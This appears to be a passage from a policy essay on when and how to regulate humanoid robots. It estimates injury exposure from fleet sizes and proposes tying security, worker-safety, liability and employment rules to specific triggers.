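The first reason to wait is that few humanoids are at work, so nobody has seen enough accidents to know whether falls, crushed fingers, burns or fires will be the main problem. A detailed law written now might focus on dramatic falls and miss something more common, such as people tripping over a robot that has stopped in a doorway.

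Rules can also freeze designs, including unsafe ones. A law could, for example, require the emergency stop that suits a fixed arm but topples a two-legged robot. Legal 500's *Covered List Roundup* (2026) explains that the FCC rule already requires a foreign robot authorised before July to stay identical to the approved version, apart from permitted software changes. Its maker would need a waiver to add a better force sensor. The FCC granted its first hardware waiver for robots on 22 October, letting Intel modify vehicles in its factories for one year.

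There is a strong case for waiting to set fixed design requirements, such as a minimum number of fingers or a required type of brake, but a weak one for delaying a duty to report injuries, because the reports would supply the knowledge that lawmakers are waiting for. In 2021, when few driverless taxis were on the road, American regulators began requiring companies to report crashes involving automated driving.

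### Estimating exposure

A simple calculation shows how much harm humanoids might do:

injuries a year = robots at work × hours each works × injuries per hour

About 4,000 humanoids may be working today, roughly one in ten of the 43,000 that IDC counted as shipped in 2025 and the first half of 2026. If shipments grew steadily to IDC's forecast of 750,000 in 2030, makers would ship about 1.4 million from 2025 to 2030. The table assumes none of them wears out and each working robot runs 2,000 hours a year. It uses two assumed injury rates because nobody knows the actual rate.

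| Fleet | Robots at work | Hours a year | Injuries at 1 per million hours | Injuries at 1 per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | 4,000 | 8 million | 8 | 80 |
| 2030, one in ten working | 140,000 | 280 million | 280 | 2,800 |
| 2030, half working | 700,000 | 1.4 billion | 1,400 | 14,000 |

American companies reported about 2.3 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in 2024, or one for every 87,000 hours worked. At the higher assumed rate, a robot would hurt people almost as often as the average American worker gets hurt or ill from work.

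Today's true figure is probably below the table's, because many working robots are behind barriers. The 2030 estimates could be too high if robots wear out quickly, or too low if many work two shifts. Household robots would also change the calculation, because one that works two hours a day runs for only 730 hours a year but spends nearly all of that time close to people.

Even 80 injuries a year worldwide would be a small public health problem, so governments have no reason to rush out detailed rules for all humanoids. But makers can't learn enough by themselves. At the lower rate, a company with 100 working robots would expect one injury every five years, and by then it would probably have replaced both the robot and its control policy several times. Regulators would need reports from all makers, along with the hours their robots worked, to notice a pattern before 2030.

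### What should trigger each rule

Lawmakers don't have to regulate everything about humanoids at once. They could tie each question to the event that makes it urgent:

| Question | Trigger | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Security and privacy | The first robots with cameras and a network connection | Already passed |
| Worker safety | Robots leave their fenced areas | Agility intends this for Digit 5 |
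| Consumer liability | Households buy or rent robots that do chores | 1X is taking orders for NEO |
| Effects on employment | Fleets large enough to change hiring | Thousands of robots at work worldwide |

Security and privacy come first. One security flaw can affect thousands of robots at once, even if they can do few chores, and a robot needs only a camera to record a family from the day it arrives. In 2022 MIT Technology Review reported that workers hired to label images from test versions of the Roomba vacuum had shared private pictures online, including one of a woman on the toilet.

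Employment comes last because few humanoids are working yet. If each of today's 4,000 working humanoids ran two shifts at half a person's speed, they would do the work of 4,000 people. In the US alone, about 3 million people move materials by hand. Even 700,000 such robots in 2030 would do the work of at most 700,000 people, spread over many countries.

Shelton goes further and argues that robots increase employment. Amazon had about 88,000 employees in 2012, when it bought the robot company Kiva. Over the next 13 years, it deployed more than a million robots and hired another 1.4 million people. But Amazon was growing rapidly and taking sales from other shops, so its hiring doesn't show how robots affected overall employment. Shelton also cites a projection of more than a million vacancies a year in manual warehouse jobs. High turnover creates many of those vacancies, so they aren't a million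 jobs that nobody wants.

Unions may reasonably object to putting employment last. A national total can hide a warehouse closure in a small town, and workers have more bargaining power before the robots arrive. In January 2026 Hyundai Motor's union in South Korea said it would not accept a single humanoid in the company's plants without an agreement. Retraining programmes also take years to set up. Governments could start collecting data now on where employers use robots, even if they wait to decide on taxes or job protection.

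Social Europe's argument is a different objection to the ordering. AI-controlled machines such as forklifts already work beside people, so the worker-safety trigger has already been met for embodied AI in general, even if most humanoids are still behind barriers. This is a good reason to base worker-safety rules on what a machine does near people rather than on whether it is humanoid.

The middle two triggers could also come in the opposite order. If NEO reaches many homes before Digit 5 leaves its fenced cells, consumers will face the risk of an unfenced humanoid before warehouse workers do. The ISO standard for balancing robots would do little to protect those consumers, because it doesn't cover household robots.

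A sudden jump in capability would be the biggest problem for this approach. If a new model made today's idle humanoids useful, makers could install it over the network. If all 43,000 robots in IDC's count started working 2,000 hours a year, exposure would rise from 8 million hours to 86 million without any new factories. The real increase would be lower because many of these robots are small or have no working fingers.

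A law that took effect once a country had, say, 100,000 humanoids would miss this increase. Regulators could instead require a safety assessment before a maker lets a robot work unfenced or adds a hazardous task, such as handling hot oil, even through an update. The rule would need a clear list of hazardous tasks, which is hard to write for a robot that can attempt almost anything a person asks. But it would apply from the first robot, so lawmakers wouldn't have to predict how quickly the technology will improve.
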